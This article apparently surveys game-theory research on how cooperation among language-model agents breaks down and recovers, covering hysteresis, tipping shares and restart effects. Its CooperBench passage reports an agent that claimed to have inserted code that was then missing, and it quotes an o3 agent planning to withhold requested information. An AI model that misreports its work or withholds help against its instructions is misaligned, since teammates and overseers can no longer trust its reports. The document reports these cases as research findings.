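# Can cooperation among AI agents recover after trust has collapsed?

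## What counts as a collapse of cooperation, and what counts as recovery?

AI agents that run on large language models increasingly work in teams, splitting up jobs and relying on each other's results to be correct. Like people, they can stop relying on one another, and they may not start again even after the original fault is gone. Economists and biologists have long studied how cooperation breaks down and returns, mostly through simple games that people or simulated players play for points. Researchers now have language models play the same games.

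Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, produced such a breakdown in a small game. Four agents must assemble a four-part password to escape from a room, and each knows one part. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part or take it on trust. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits one, the game removes an agent at random. Three of the agents are copies of one model, and the fourth follows a script, which let Chen control when it failed. When the fourth agent was always right, teams of Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 1.33 checks a game, compared with 4.86 for copies that carried no memory from one game to the next. When the fourth agent was right for three games and then wrong in two, the average was 2.51. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average was 2.20 when the fourth agent was always right and 2.87 when it failed in the same way. Checking fell again once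 the scripted agent became reliable, but more slowly than it had when trust first formed.

Trust here means an agent's expectation that a partner will do its part, whether or not the agent feels anything. It is measured by the risks the agent takes in relying on that partner. An agent cooperates when it helps the others at some loss to itself, and defects when it withholds that help. Cooperation collapses when play shifts from mostly cooperative to mostly uncooperative and stays that way. By that standard, Chen's teams lost some trust but did not collapse, since they still checked much less than the copies without memory. Cooperation recovers when it returns to roughly its earlier level and remains there.

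### The two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points one player earns, with the letter game theorists use for each payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

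Defecting earns two points more than cooperating against a partner who cooperates, and one point more against a partner who defects. In a single round, a player who cares only about points therefore defects whatever the partner does. Two such players earn 1 point each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

Cooperation can earn more than defection when the game is repeated. If the same two players meet again after each round with probability w, called the continuation probability, they can expect to play 1/(1 − w) rounds in all, which is ten if w is 0.9 and a hundred if w is 0.99. With a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − w) points on average. Defecting from the start earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, for an average total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation earns at least as much whenever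 w is 1/2 or more, and at w = 0.9 it earns 30 points while defection earns 14. Experimenters often prefer a chance of continuing to a fixed number of rounds because a known last round removes this advantage. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so defection is safe there, which makes it safe in the round before, and so on back to the first.

A strategy is a rule for choosing in each round. Five of them recur in the research on recovery:

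- Always defect: defect in every round.
- Tit for tat: cooperate first, then copy the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for good.
- Generous tit for tat: play tit for tat, but sometimes answer a defection with cooperation, with a set probability.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: repeat the last move if it earned 5 or 3, and switch if it earned 1 or 0.

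Tit for tat became famous by winning computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, as *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* recounts. Win-stay, lose-shift became a serious rival when Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* that it succeeded in simulated evolution. The rules differ most in what they do after a defection. *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task* points out, for instance, that two tit-for-tat players who have settled into defecting on each other cannot return to cooperation.

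The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran with people, four players receive 20 tokens each per round, and each decides how many to keep and how many to pay into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, whoever paid it in. A player's income is therefore

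20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

Each contributed token produces 1.6 tokens for the group but only 0.4 for the contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping it. If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 tokens, 20 kept and 24 from the pot, while the others earn 24 each.

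Despite that arithmetic, people's contributions tend to start fairly high and then decline over the rounds, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes in its review of the older experiments. When Fehr and Gächter's participants had no means of punishing one another, between 53 and 75 per cent of them contributed nothing by the tenth and last round. Cooperation can decline like this without an outside shock, which affects what a recovery should be compared with.

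### How a language-model agent plays

A language model plays these games by reading and writing text. *The Memory Curse* (2026) prints the full instructions that its agents receive. The prompt gives the player's number, the round and the rules of the game. It adds that the partner will see the chosen action, that there is a 99 per cent chance of another round, and that the goal is to earn as much as possible in the long run. It then lists the results of past rounds, going back a set number of rounds called the history window. The model writes brief reasoning and ends with an action in a prescribed format. A program reads the action and calculates the points, and the next prompt includes the new result.

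Details of this procedure can affect the result. The words "cooperate" and "defect" have moral connotations, and the prisoner's dilemma appears many times in a model's training text, so *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two actions blue and yellow and never names the game. In the ten-round games of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an answer that the program cannot read after one retry counts as a defection, so the other agent may respond to a formatting error as if it were a hostile act. The group game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) follows much the same procedure. Three agents read the rules, some worked examples and everybody's past moves, and each replies "contribute" or "keep".

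A reinforcement learner, the older kind of artificial player, stores its experience in its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Training adjusts these over many games so that actions that earned more become more likely. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), for example, some of the players of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma rely on a predictive network that the researchers train afresh in each of 30 phases on records of play. Deleting a log of past games does not remove what such a player has learned about defection. A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it plays. What it has learned about its current partner is in the prompt, where an experimenter can shorten or delete it between rounds.

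The contrast is only partial. A language model brings general habits from its training to every game. Given a long enough record of its own actions and their rewards, it can also improve its choices without any change to its weights, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls in-context reinforcement learning. Some newer agents learn both in context and by updating their weights, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies how the two work together. Results from agents with fixed weights may not carry over to these newer agents.

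### Incentive, belief and ability

Cooperation can stop because agents gain more by defecting, because each agent expects the others to defect, or because an agent is unable to do its part. These causes can look identical to an observer, but a fix for one may not help with another.

An incentive problem exists when an agent would gain by defecting even if it were certain its partner would cooperate. The single-round prisoner's dilemma is one example, and recent language models tend to defect in such games. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports how six models played a set of them, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The average score was 0.072 in the unmodified games and 0.587 when the same partners met repeatedly. The remedy for an incentive problem is to change the consequences of defecting, either by changing the payoffs or by giving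 the agents more future interactions with each other. Reassuring such agents about each other's good intentions would only make it safer for them to exploit each other.

A failure of belief can occur even when the incentives are good. At w = 0.9, two players who trust each other can expect 30 points each. But if each is convinced that the other will always defect, each expects to earn 0 a round by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both defect and confirm the other's expectation. Raising w to 0.99 does not help as long as they remain convinced. Each player lacks evidence that the other would respond to cooperation. A run of reliable behaviour could supply it, as could a believable promise or a cooperative first move by one side. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, the biologist Robert Trivers listed both requirements for reciprocal help: the two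 parties must be likely to meet again, and they must trust each other.

Agents may fail to cooperate because they lack the ability. This is easy to overlook in the games, where cooperating takes a single word, but in real work it can be hard. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two compatible features to add to the same software, with separate workspaces and a message channel. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. In one failed run, an agent promised to insert a check at particular lines and later reported it done, but the code was missing after the merge. The partner had relied on that promise and had no way to verify it. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with colleagues who send irrelevant answers, give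 too little detail or don't reply at all. None of this need be defection. An agent that treats it as defection and retaliates will turn a technical fault into a breakdown of trust. It would be more useful to make a clearer request or give the partner something it can verify.

It takes an experiment to tell whether agents are unwilling to cooperate or unable to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks that required pieces of information from one another. A sender lost nothing by sharing a piece and kept its own copy, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, the remaining shortfall came from agents that did not answer them. When a program answered all the requests, the shortfall came from agents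 that did not ask properly or did not submit finished work. The researchers also tested two remedies, a small bonus for each piece shared and an explicit three-step instruction to ask, send and submit. The table shows three of their eight models. The first three columns of figures give output as a share of what perfect play would yield, and the last two give the change from the model's own starting output.

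| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Answers automated | With bonus | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% | +83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +75% | +99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +10% | +21% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but did not share information, and paying it to share nearly tripled its output. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but handled its own tasks badly, and the bonus helped it little. GPT-5-mini does not fit this pattern, because its problem was also sharing, yet it gained more from the instruction to "send information to those who ask" than from the bonus. This may be because the instruction tells an unwilling agent what to do as much as a confused one. The experiment also did not measure the agents' beliefs. One o3 agent wrote in its private reasoning: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain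 what I need." It may have been bargaining or expecting others to hold back, but it could equally have misread the rules, since senders kept their copies.

### Measuring a recovery

Three quantities describe a recovery: the level that cooperation reaches, the time it takes to get there, and how long it stays.

The level needs a standard of comparison. A group's own behaviour before the trouble is the obvious one, but contributions in public goods games fall even when nothing happens, so a group that ends below its starting point may have recovered completely from the shock. A similar group that had no shock is the better yardstick. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, build their measure on this comparison. They record how well the group does from the shock (at time t₀) to its lowest point (t₁), and from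 there to the end of the observation (t₂), and they divide each total by that of an undisturbed run. This gives a failure profile F and a recovery profile G, which combine into one score:

score = [t₀ + F(t₁ − t₀) + G(t₂ − t₁)] / t₂.

A score of 1 means the group did as well as it would have if nothing had happened. The formula can be used even if the group never fully recovers.

A single score makes groups easy to rank, but it can hide whether cooperation recovered. Suppose a shock comes in round 20, the low point in round 30 and the end in round 60. A group that runs at half its normal level during the fall and then averages 90 per cent scores 0.87, the same as a group that stays around 80 per cent throughout and never improves. The score also depends on the baseline. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups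 of people with groups of GPT-4 agents that harvested apples from a shared orchard, and measured them all against a common baseline. People scored higher in every setting, but part of that gap may come from how the groups harvested before any shock rather than how well they recovered afterwards.

Recovery time is easy to measure once the target is fixed, for example at 90 per cent of the undisturbed level, but many experiments end too early to reach it. Chen's experiment ran for eleven games, and most of the models had not returned to their lowest rate of checking by the end. For those models, we know only that full recovery takes more than eleven games, if it happens. Recovery must also last. A rise in contributions that fades after a few rounds does not count, and neither does cooperation that lasts only while an experimenter keeps paying for it. The most demanding test is whether cooperation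 survives the next defection.

The number of players changes what recovery involves. In a pair, a player can aim a response at the one partner who defected, and cooperation may recover if that partner changes course once. In a group, a member who stops contributing to a common pot hurts the loyal contributors along with the free rider. When Fehr and Gächter's participants had no option to punish, they saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who had held back. In a population, partners change, and an agent that makes peace with one partner may never meet that partner again. Fehr and Gächter approached this condition by reshuffling 24 people into new groups of four every round, which left a chance of less than 0.05 per cent of meeting the same three people in the next round. Recovery in a population depends on what share of its members cooperate and on whether newcomers can learn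 how a stranger has behaved. Tewolde's models scored 0.587 when they met the same partner repeatedly, but only 0.321 when they met new partners and saw those partners' recent records, and 0.227 when the records also traced the past dealings of the partners' own partners.

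## Why can defection persist after its cause has gone?

A member of a population does better by cooperating only when enough of the others reciprocate. A temporary problem, such as a period in which partners rarely meet twice, can leave so few cooperators that defecting remains the better choice after the problem ends. Physicists use the term hysteresis for this kind of dependence on the past, as when a piece of iron stays magnetic after the magnet is removed. A population shows hysteresis if past events leave it defecting under the same conditions in which it used to cooperate.

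### The tipping share

A small model shows how defection can persist after its cause has gone. Each agent in a large population follows one of two rules, tit for tat or always defect. Agents meet at random, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continues after each round with probability w, and then move on to new partners. More agents adopt whichever rule earns more. The table gives the average total that the agent on the left earns from one repeated game, with the value at w = 0.9 in brackets.

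| | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 3/(1 − w) (30) | w/(1 − w) (9) |
| **Always defect** | 5 + w/(1 − w) (14) | 1/(1 − w) (10) |

Against a permanent defector, tit for tat earns one point less than defecting would, because it cooperates once before it starts to retaliate. That loss is the same whatever w is. Against another tit-for-tat player, it earns (4w − 2)/(1 − w) points more than defecting would, which is 16 points at w = 0.9. If a share p of the population plays tit for tat, an agent has a chance p of making that gain and a chance 1 − p of taking the one-point loss. Tit for tat therefore does better on average when

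p × (4w − 2)/(1 − w) > 1 − p,

which simplifies to

p > (1 − w)/(3w − 1).

The expression on the right is the tipping share. At w = 0.9 it is 1/17, so tit for tat does better than defecting once about 6 per cent of the population plays it. The tipping share rises to one half at w = 0.6 and to 1 at w = 0.5, below which defecting does better even against a reciprocator. Above the tipping share, more agents adopt tit for tat, which increases its advantage, until everyone plays it. Below the tipping share, defection spreads in the same way. For any w between 0.5 and 1, the population can therefore settle into full cooperation or full defection, depending on how many agents play tit for tat at the start.

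### The way down and the way back

The next table shows three populations at different values of w. In the first, nearly everyone reciprocates. The other two have been through a collapse, and only 10 per cent of members still play tit for tat in one and 2 per cent in the other.

| w | Tipping share | Nearly all reciprocate | 10% reciprocate | 2% reciprocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | none is enough | cooperation collapses | defection wins | defection wins |
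| 0.6 | 50% | cooperation holds | defection wins | defection wins |
| 0.8 | 14% | cooperation holds | defection wins | defection wins |
| 0.9 | 6% | cooperation holds | cooperation spreads | defection wins |
| 0.97 | 1.6% | cooperation holds | cooperation spreads | cooperation spreads |

Suppose w is normally 0.9 and partnerships then start to get shorter. Established cooperation survives at 0.8 and at 0.6, and collapses only when w falls to about 0.5. If w then rises again when 10 per cent of the agents still reciprocate, cooperation starts to spread only when w passes about 0.85. With 2 per cent left, w has to pass about 0.96, so a complete return to the normal 0.9 leaves the population defecting.

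How long w stays low matters as much as how far it falls. If w drops to 0.45 but returns to 0.9 while 30 per cent of the agents still play tit for tat, cooperation recovers without help. If w returns to 0.9 much later, cooperation does not recover. If no reciprocators remain, no value of w below 1 can restore cooperation, because a lone newcomer meets only defectors and loses a point to each of them. Reciprocators then have to come from elsewhere, which is one reason researchers have tried adding steady cooperators to a population.

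The model leaves out several things. It has only two rules, so no agent plays a more forgiving strategy that might do better after a collapse. Its agents never make mistakes, although one mistake is enough to set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other. Its population is so large that random variation averages out, whereas in a group of twenty a few lucky reciprocators might push their share past the tipping share. The agents also never look ahead. They switch rules only after one has earned more than the other, so news that w has risen doesn't change their behavior until the rise affects their scores. When the players are people, this lack of foresight is the most important omission.

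### How clustering lowers the bar

Random meeting is the assumption that hurts a small minority most. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1981 what happens without it. Suppose there are very few reciprocators, so that defectors nearly always meet other defectors and earn 10 points a game at w = 0.9. A reciprocator that plays a share q of its games with other reciprocators earns

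30q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + 21q

points on average. That beats 10 as soon as q exceeds 1/21.

The gap between 1/17 and 1/21 matters more than its size suggests, because the tipping share counts how many reciprocators there are, while q measures how often they meet each other, and a tiny minority can have a high q. With 2 per cent reciprocators and random meeting, w has to exceed 0.96 for cooperation to grow. If those same agents play a little over one game in twenty among themselves, it can start to grow at w = 0.9. The difference is larger when partnerships are shorter. At w = 0.6, a few reciprocators need to meet each other in one game out of six, whereas under random meeting half the population would have to reciprocate. Whoever runs a system of AI agents could in principle raise q directly, by letting agents pick their partners or by pairing those with good records.

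### Simulations of the full loop

Two groups of researchers have traced such loops in simulations by changing one condition slowly and then changing it back. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, varied the multiplier r in a public goods game. Their 1,024 simulated individuals played in groups of five. Each contributor put in one unit, which the game multiplied by r and split equally among the group, so a contributor got back more than it put in only if r was above 5. Each individual inherited a probability of contributing and a probability of punishing non-contributors. A punisher took 0.2 units from each non-contributor in its group at a cost of 0.05 units to itself. After each round of games, the program replaced 2 per cent of the population, and high earners were more likely to leave offspring. Occasional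 mutations replaced an inherited probability with a random one.

Punishment lowers the r at which contributing becomes worthwhile. In theory, this threshold is 5 minus four times the share of individuals who punish, and when punishment evolved freely, cooperation took over at an r of about 4.15. Hintze and Adami then raised r very slowly from a low value and lowered it again, averaging over 100 runs. As r fell, cooperation gave way to defection close to 4.15, but as r rose, defection lasted well beyond that point, even though mutation kept producing new contributors. The two paths differed much less without punishment.

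Defection can persist because punishment works only when many agents punish. A lone punisher among defectors pays to fine all of them and deters almost nobody, so punishers die out and the threshold rises back to its level without them. Hintze and Adami also describe how cooperation could fail with no outside cause. When nearly everyone contributes, there is hardly anyone to punish, so the inherited tendency to punish drifts at random. If it drifts low enough, defectors can return even though r has not changed. They expect periods of cooperation and defection to alternate near the threshold.

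In *Cooperation in changing environments* (2013), Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues instead varied the temptation to defect. They placed 120,000 agents on networks where each played only with its neighbours. Mutual cooperation earned 1 point, defecting on a cooperator earned b (the temptation), and everything else earned nothing. After each round, an agent looked at one random neighbour and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied it with a probability that rose with the difference. Each agent either cooperated with all of its neighbours or defected on all of them, rather than reciprocating.

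Most cases showed no hysteresis. When the researchers raised b until cooperation fell, then lowered it before cooperation had nearly vanished, cooperation retraced its path exactly. On networks with randomly placed links, the path became irreversible only once all but about 0.2 per cent of agents (roughly 240 of 120,000) were defecting, or all but that many were cooperating. Networks in which every agent had the same number of neighbours were always reversible. Most networks with a few very well-connected hubs were too, but about 5 per cent showed strong hysteresis. In these, cooperation did not return to nearly everyone until b fell below 1, where defecting on a cooperator earns less than cooperating. When the researchers added a rule that kept a few cooperators and defectors alive, and pushed a further 100 hub networks closer to full defection and full cooperation, all of them showed strong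 hysteresis.

Clusters of linked agents that always cooperate can survive a collapse on these networks. As b rose on the randomly linked networks, one giant cluster held together until b was about 1.16. By 1.23 it had broken into about 160 pieces, and by 1.8 only one small cluster was left. When b was lowered again, that cluster barely grew until b had fallen to about 1.6. The paths for rising and falling b matched between 1.5 and 1.23, then diverged again below 1.23 because separate clusters took longer to join than the giant one had taken to break apart.

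Cooperation can recover from a deeper collapse on the networks than in the well-mixed model. When agents meet at random, a fall to 10 per cent can already be too far, while on the networks cooperation could fall to a small fraction of that and still recover. The games differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the clustering argument gives reason to expect this difference. As long as a few cooperators still have each other as neighbours, the rest of the population can recover around them.

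### Do people get stuck in the same way?

To test people for hysteresis, an experimenter needs the same group to cooperate under one set of rules, stop cooperating under a worse set, and then play under the first set again. Most experiments on changing rules leave out the last step.

In *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, Duffy and Fehr (2017) divided 140 students into 14 groups of ten. In each round, the computer paired the members of a group at random and anonymously. A die roll then ended the sequence with probability 1/6, so w, the probability of another round, was 5/6. Two cooperators earned 20 each, two defectors earned 10 each, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The researchers varied only the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. When it was 25 or 30, the game was a prisoner's dilemma. When it was 10 or 15, the game was a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best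 reply to a cooperator but is risky because the partner may defect. Each group played about 30 rounds of one game, about 30 of the other, and then the first again.

| Order of games (earnings from defecting on a cooperator) | Cooperation, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (10), dilemma (30), stag hunt (10) | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Stag hunt (15), dilemma (25), stag hunt (15) | 68% | 5% | 67% |
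| Dilemma (30), stag hunt (10), dilemma (30) | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| Dilemma (25), stag hunt (15), dilemma (25) | 10% | 63% | 12% |

The first two rows test for hysteresis, and the defection did not last. Seven groups started with a stag hunt. Six of them cooperated in most rounds of the first stage, then defected almost totally for a long spell, and each finished at or above its original level of cooperation. The seventh cooperated only 24 per cent of the time at first and 11 per cent at the end, so it had little cooperation to recover.

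Between 80 and 100 per cent of the players in the six groups cooperated in the first round after the good payoffs returned. A model like the one above would have predicted continued defection. In a single round of the stag hunt with 15, cooperating earns more than defecting only if more than two thirds of the others cooperate, and with 10, only if more than half do. Players had just seen nine out of ten partners defect, so if they had copied whatever had been earning more, they would have kept defecting.

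The threshold still applied, however. Eight groups played the stag hunt with 15 straight after a dilemma. In six of them, at least 70 per cent of the players cooperated in the first round, just above the threshold of two thirds, and average cooperation over the whole stage was between 78 and 99 per cent. In the other two, only 40 per cent cooperated at first, and the averages were 9 and 11 per cent. One of those two was the group that had never cooperated much. The other had begun with the dilemma, and its defection carried over into a game in which most groups cooperated. The tipping share seems to describe what happens after the first round, but the model does not account for a whole group moving from one side of it to the other in a single round.

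The players' expectations explain how cooperation recovered. Duffy and Fehr asked most of the participants how many of the other nine would cooperate. In the two groups that answered this question in the first treatment, the average answer was about half at the start of the dilemma and almost all when the stag hunt came back. The change of game was hard to miss because the computer showed one payoff table in red and the other in black, and all ten players knew that the others saw the same colours. Each player therefore had a reason to expect the others to change course too, without having to infer it from a partner's behaviour. It may also have helped that the payoffs had plainly caused the earlier defection, so nobody had to forgive anybody. A collapse that starts with a betrayal, or one whose cause ends without the agents noticing, might be much harder to reverse, but this experiment did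 not test either case.

In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) changed w, the probability of another round, partway through the experiment. Their 168 participants played 25 rounds of long games (w = 7/8) and 25 rounds of short games (w = 1/8), in one order or the other. Among those who played the short games first, cooperation had fallen to 18 per cent by round 25, but it rose to 55 per cent in round 26, when the long games began. Their overall cooperation in the long games was no lower than that of people who had started with them. Among those who played the long games first, cooperation fell only from 48 to 40 per cent at the switch, and then declined further.

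The experiment switched conditions once and never switched back, so it does not test hysteresis. It is also an easy case for recovery. With mutual cooperation earning 4, the tipping share at w = 7/8 is just under 5 per cent, so even the well-mixed model allows for a recovery if a fair part of the remaining 18 per cent were reciprocators. The speed of the recovery is more informative than its direction, because imitation does not triple cooperation in one round. As in Duffy and Fehr's experiment, everyone had just heard the new rules, which may explain the jump. Arechar and colleagues found that past experience helped in one way. In the long games, people who had already played the short ones relied more on tit for tat and less on grim trigger, perhaps because they had defected a lot themselves and took it less personally when someone else did.

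### What people carry over from earlier partners

In *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018) measured how much of the past's influence remains after an announced change of rules. People played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with w = 0.75 and had a new partner for each one. Before each game, a random draw with equal odds decided whether defecting would be fined. The analysis covers 325 opening moves from the later part of the experiment.

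| | No fine in the previous game | Fine in the previous game |
|---|---|---|
| **No fine now** | 14% cooperated | 17% cooperated |
| **Fine now** | 41% cooperated | 52% cooperated |

The rule in force mattered most. A fine in the current game raised cooperation by about 36 percentage points, and a fine in the previous game added about 5. Those 5 points disappeared once the researchers controlled for the previous partner's choice. Someone whose last partner had cooperated was 13 points more likely to cooperate with the next one, with or without a fine. People also cooperated more if their last partner had faced a fine in the game before they met, even though they had not faced that fine themselves and did not know about it.

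This suggests how defection could spread past its cause among people who keep changing partners. Someone who meets a defector cooperates less with the next partner, who then has a bad experience even if the original cause never affected them. But the experiment switched fines at random from game to game, so it never let cooperation collapse and then restored the conditions. The current rule also had nearly three times the effect of the last partner's behaviour, so a collapse of this kind would be fairly shallow.

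*Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2021) found that a past fine lowered cooperation in the early games. People were still finding out what others were like, and they could learn little about that from a partner who cooperated under threat of a fine. The paper estimates that, compared with having met a partner who defected when there was no fine, having met one who cooperated raises later cooperation by 10 per cent if there was no fine at the time, and by only 5 per cent if there was. Cooperation that people believe is voluntary should therefore help a group recover more than cooperation under compulsion.

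### When cooperation outlasts its cause

Hysteresis can also sustain cooperation. Arechar and colleagues cite a price-fixing experiment by Fonseca and Normann, in which participants who had first been allowed to talk were much better at colluding in silence afterwards than those who began in silence.

In *Reverberation effect of communication in a public goods game* (Bershadskyy, 2023), 384 students played three blocks of ten periods in groups of four, and nobody met a former group member again in a later block. Each player had 20 tokens a period, and the game doubled whatever the group paid in. Before the second block, the groups talked for three minutes by video. In the third block, 65 of the 96 groups played without talking, as in the first. Out of a possible 800 tokens, these groups contributed an average of 494 in the first block, 767 in the second and 629 in the third. Their contributions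 in the third block stayed fairly high for about seven periods, then fell so steeply that by the last period they were no higher than at the end of the first block.

Bershadskyy restored the original rules, as a test of hysteresis requires, but the temporary change had helped cooperation. The experiment therefore measures how long cooperation outlasts its support and can't show how long defection outlasts a shock. It also lacks a comparison group that played three silent blocks. Starting a new block can raise contributions even under unchanged rules, which may explain part of the difference between 494 and 629. Bershadskyy argues against this explanation because, in earlier experiments, contributions after a plain restart stayed below their level at the start of the first block, whereas here they began above it.

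### Populations of language models

No published experiment appears to have made defection profitable in a cooperating population of language-model agents until cooperation collapsed, and then restored the original conditions. A simple experiment could lower w in steps from 0.9 to 0.4 and raise it again in the same steps, while keeping it at 0.9 for a control population. Given the human results, it may also be worth varying whether the agents are told of each change. A prompt that states the current w gives every agent the kind of public signal that Duffy and Fehr's players had, but the same prompt may also contain a long list of recent defections. It is unknown which would influence a language model more.

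Among studies of cooperation, the shared-orchard experiment by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues comes closest to comparing the same conditions before and after a collapse, though the researchers did not set out to do this. Their groups of language-model agents were very sensitive to disruptions and did clearly better when they could exchange messages, while messages made little difference for groups of people.

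There is one clear demonstration of hysteresis in language-model agents, and it concerns opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated populations of 50 agents running on the same model. At each step the program picked one agent, told it what all the others currently supported, and asked it to choose between two positions. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and no points were at stake. Across nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent picked the first position nearly always fitted one formula:

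P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the balance of opinion among the other agents, from −1 if they all hold the second position to +1 if they all hold the first. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for example, an agent picks the first position about 60 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split, but only about 3 per cent of the time when they all hold the second. A population of such agents would drift towards the first position from an even start, but it could stay at the second for a very long time if something once pushed it there.

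To push the population towards one opinion, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that never changed their position, and later removed them. On a pair of opinions about how to classify gender, 35 stubborn agents were enough to shift a population running on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and it kept its new position after they left. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, 225 stubborn agents also shifted the population, but it returned to its original position as soon as they left, because the model's own leaning was too strong for a second stable state to exist. When the researchers slowly increased and then decreased the number of stubborn agents on the gender question, the population followed a different path during the decrease than during the increase, as in the simulated public goods games. They estimate that this can happen for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Gemma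 and about 30 per cent with ChatGPT.

Those agents had no memory, but seeing what the others were currently doing was enough to keep the population from changing. If language-model agents follow the majority in the same way when they choose between cooperating and defecting, wiping their memories would not end defection in a population where every agent can still see the others defect. This is a conjecture, because payoffs could weaken or strengthen the effect. An agent that sees it would gain by cooperating has a reason to break with the majority, but in a well-mixed population below the tipping share, defecting has the higher payoff, which would give agents another reason to follow the majority.

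## Does starting the game again restore cooperation?

Duffy and Fehr's players went back to cooperating once the payoffs improved and everyone could see that they had. A restart changes less, because the experimenter only announces that a finished game will begin again, with the same rules and often the same people. In public goods games, contributions tend to jump when the game restarts, even though the payoffs have not changed. Economists call this the restart effect.

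### A jump, then another decline

Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, first reported the effect while testing whether contributions fall because people gradually learn how the game works. Groups of five played ten rounds, and each player had 50 tokens a round. A token earned one cent for a player who kept it, or half a cent for every member of the group if it went into the pot. Some players stayed in one group throughout, and a computer placed the others in new groups after every round. Average contributions fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8 in the fixed groups, where 70 per cent of players contributed nothing in the tenth round, and from 25.4 to 12.2 in the changing groups.

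Andreoni then told 35 of the players that they had finished early and had time for another ten rounds. When play restarted, the 15 in fixed groups contributed on average only 0.2 tokens less than in their original first round, and they stayed close to their original path for the next two rounds. Six of them contributed exactly the same amount as in round 1. The average contribution of the 20 in changing groups rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 two rounds later. Andreoni concluded that learning was unlikely to explain the decline, because people who had learned that keeping tokens pays would hardly forget it so quickly.

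The budget ran out after three of the promised ten rounds, too early to see whether the revival would last. Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, ran all ten rounds with groups of four. Contributions in fixed groups jumped again, then declined as before and ended even lower than at the end of the first game, so the restart effect was a brief rise, not a recovery. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, compared their two experiments, which had opposite results on whether fixed or changing groups contribute more in the first ten rounds. In both experiments, the restart had a much larger effect on fixed groups.

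People in a fixed group know how their groupmates have behaved and that they will play with them again. *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game* (Chaudhuri, 2018) partly separated these two factors. The 188 students played in groups of four, with 10 tokens each per round and a pot that doubled in value. They did not know in advance about the restarts before rounds 11 and 16. The "fixed" groups could change only at a restart, so a player might then face new people but would keep them for five rounds. Some players also had to predict their groupmates' contributions. The table shows average contributions in tokens.

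| | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 11 (restart) | Round 15 | Round 16 (restart) | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 5.5 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Fixed groups, with predictions | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Changing groups | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Changing groups, with predictions | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Neither restart had a statistically significant effect in the changing groups. Players in those groups also started again with new groupmates, so that alone does not seem to be enough to restore cooperation. Expecting to play several rounds with the same people appears to matter more.

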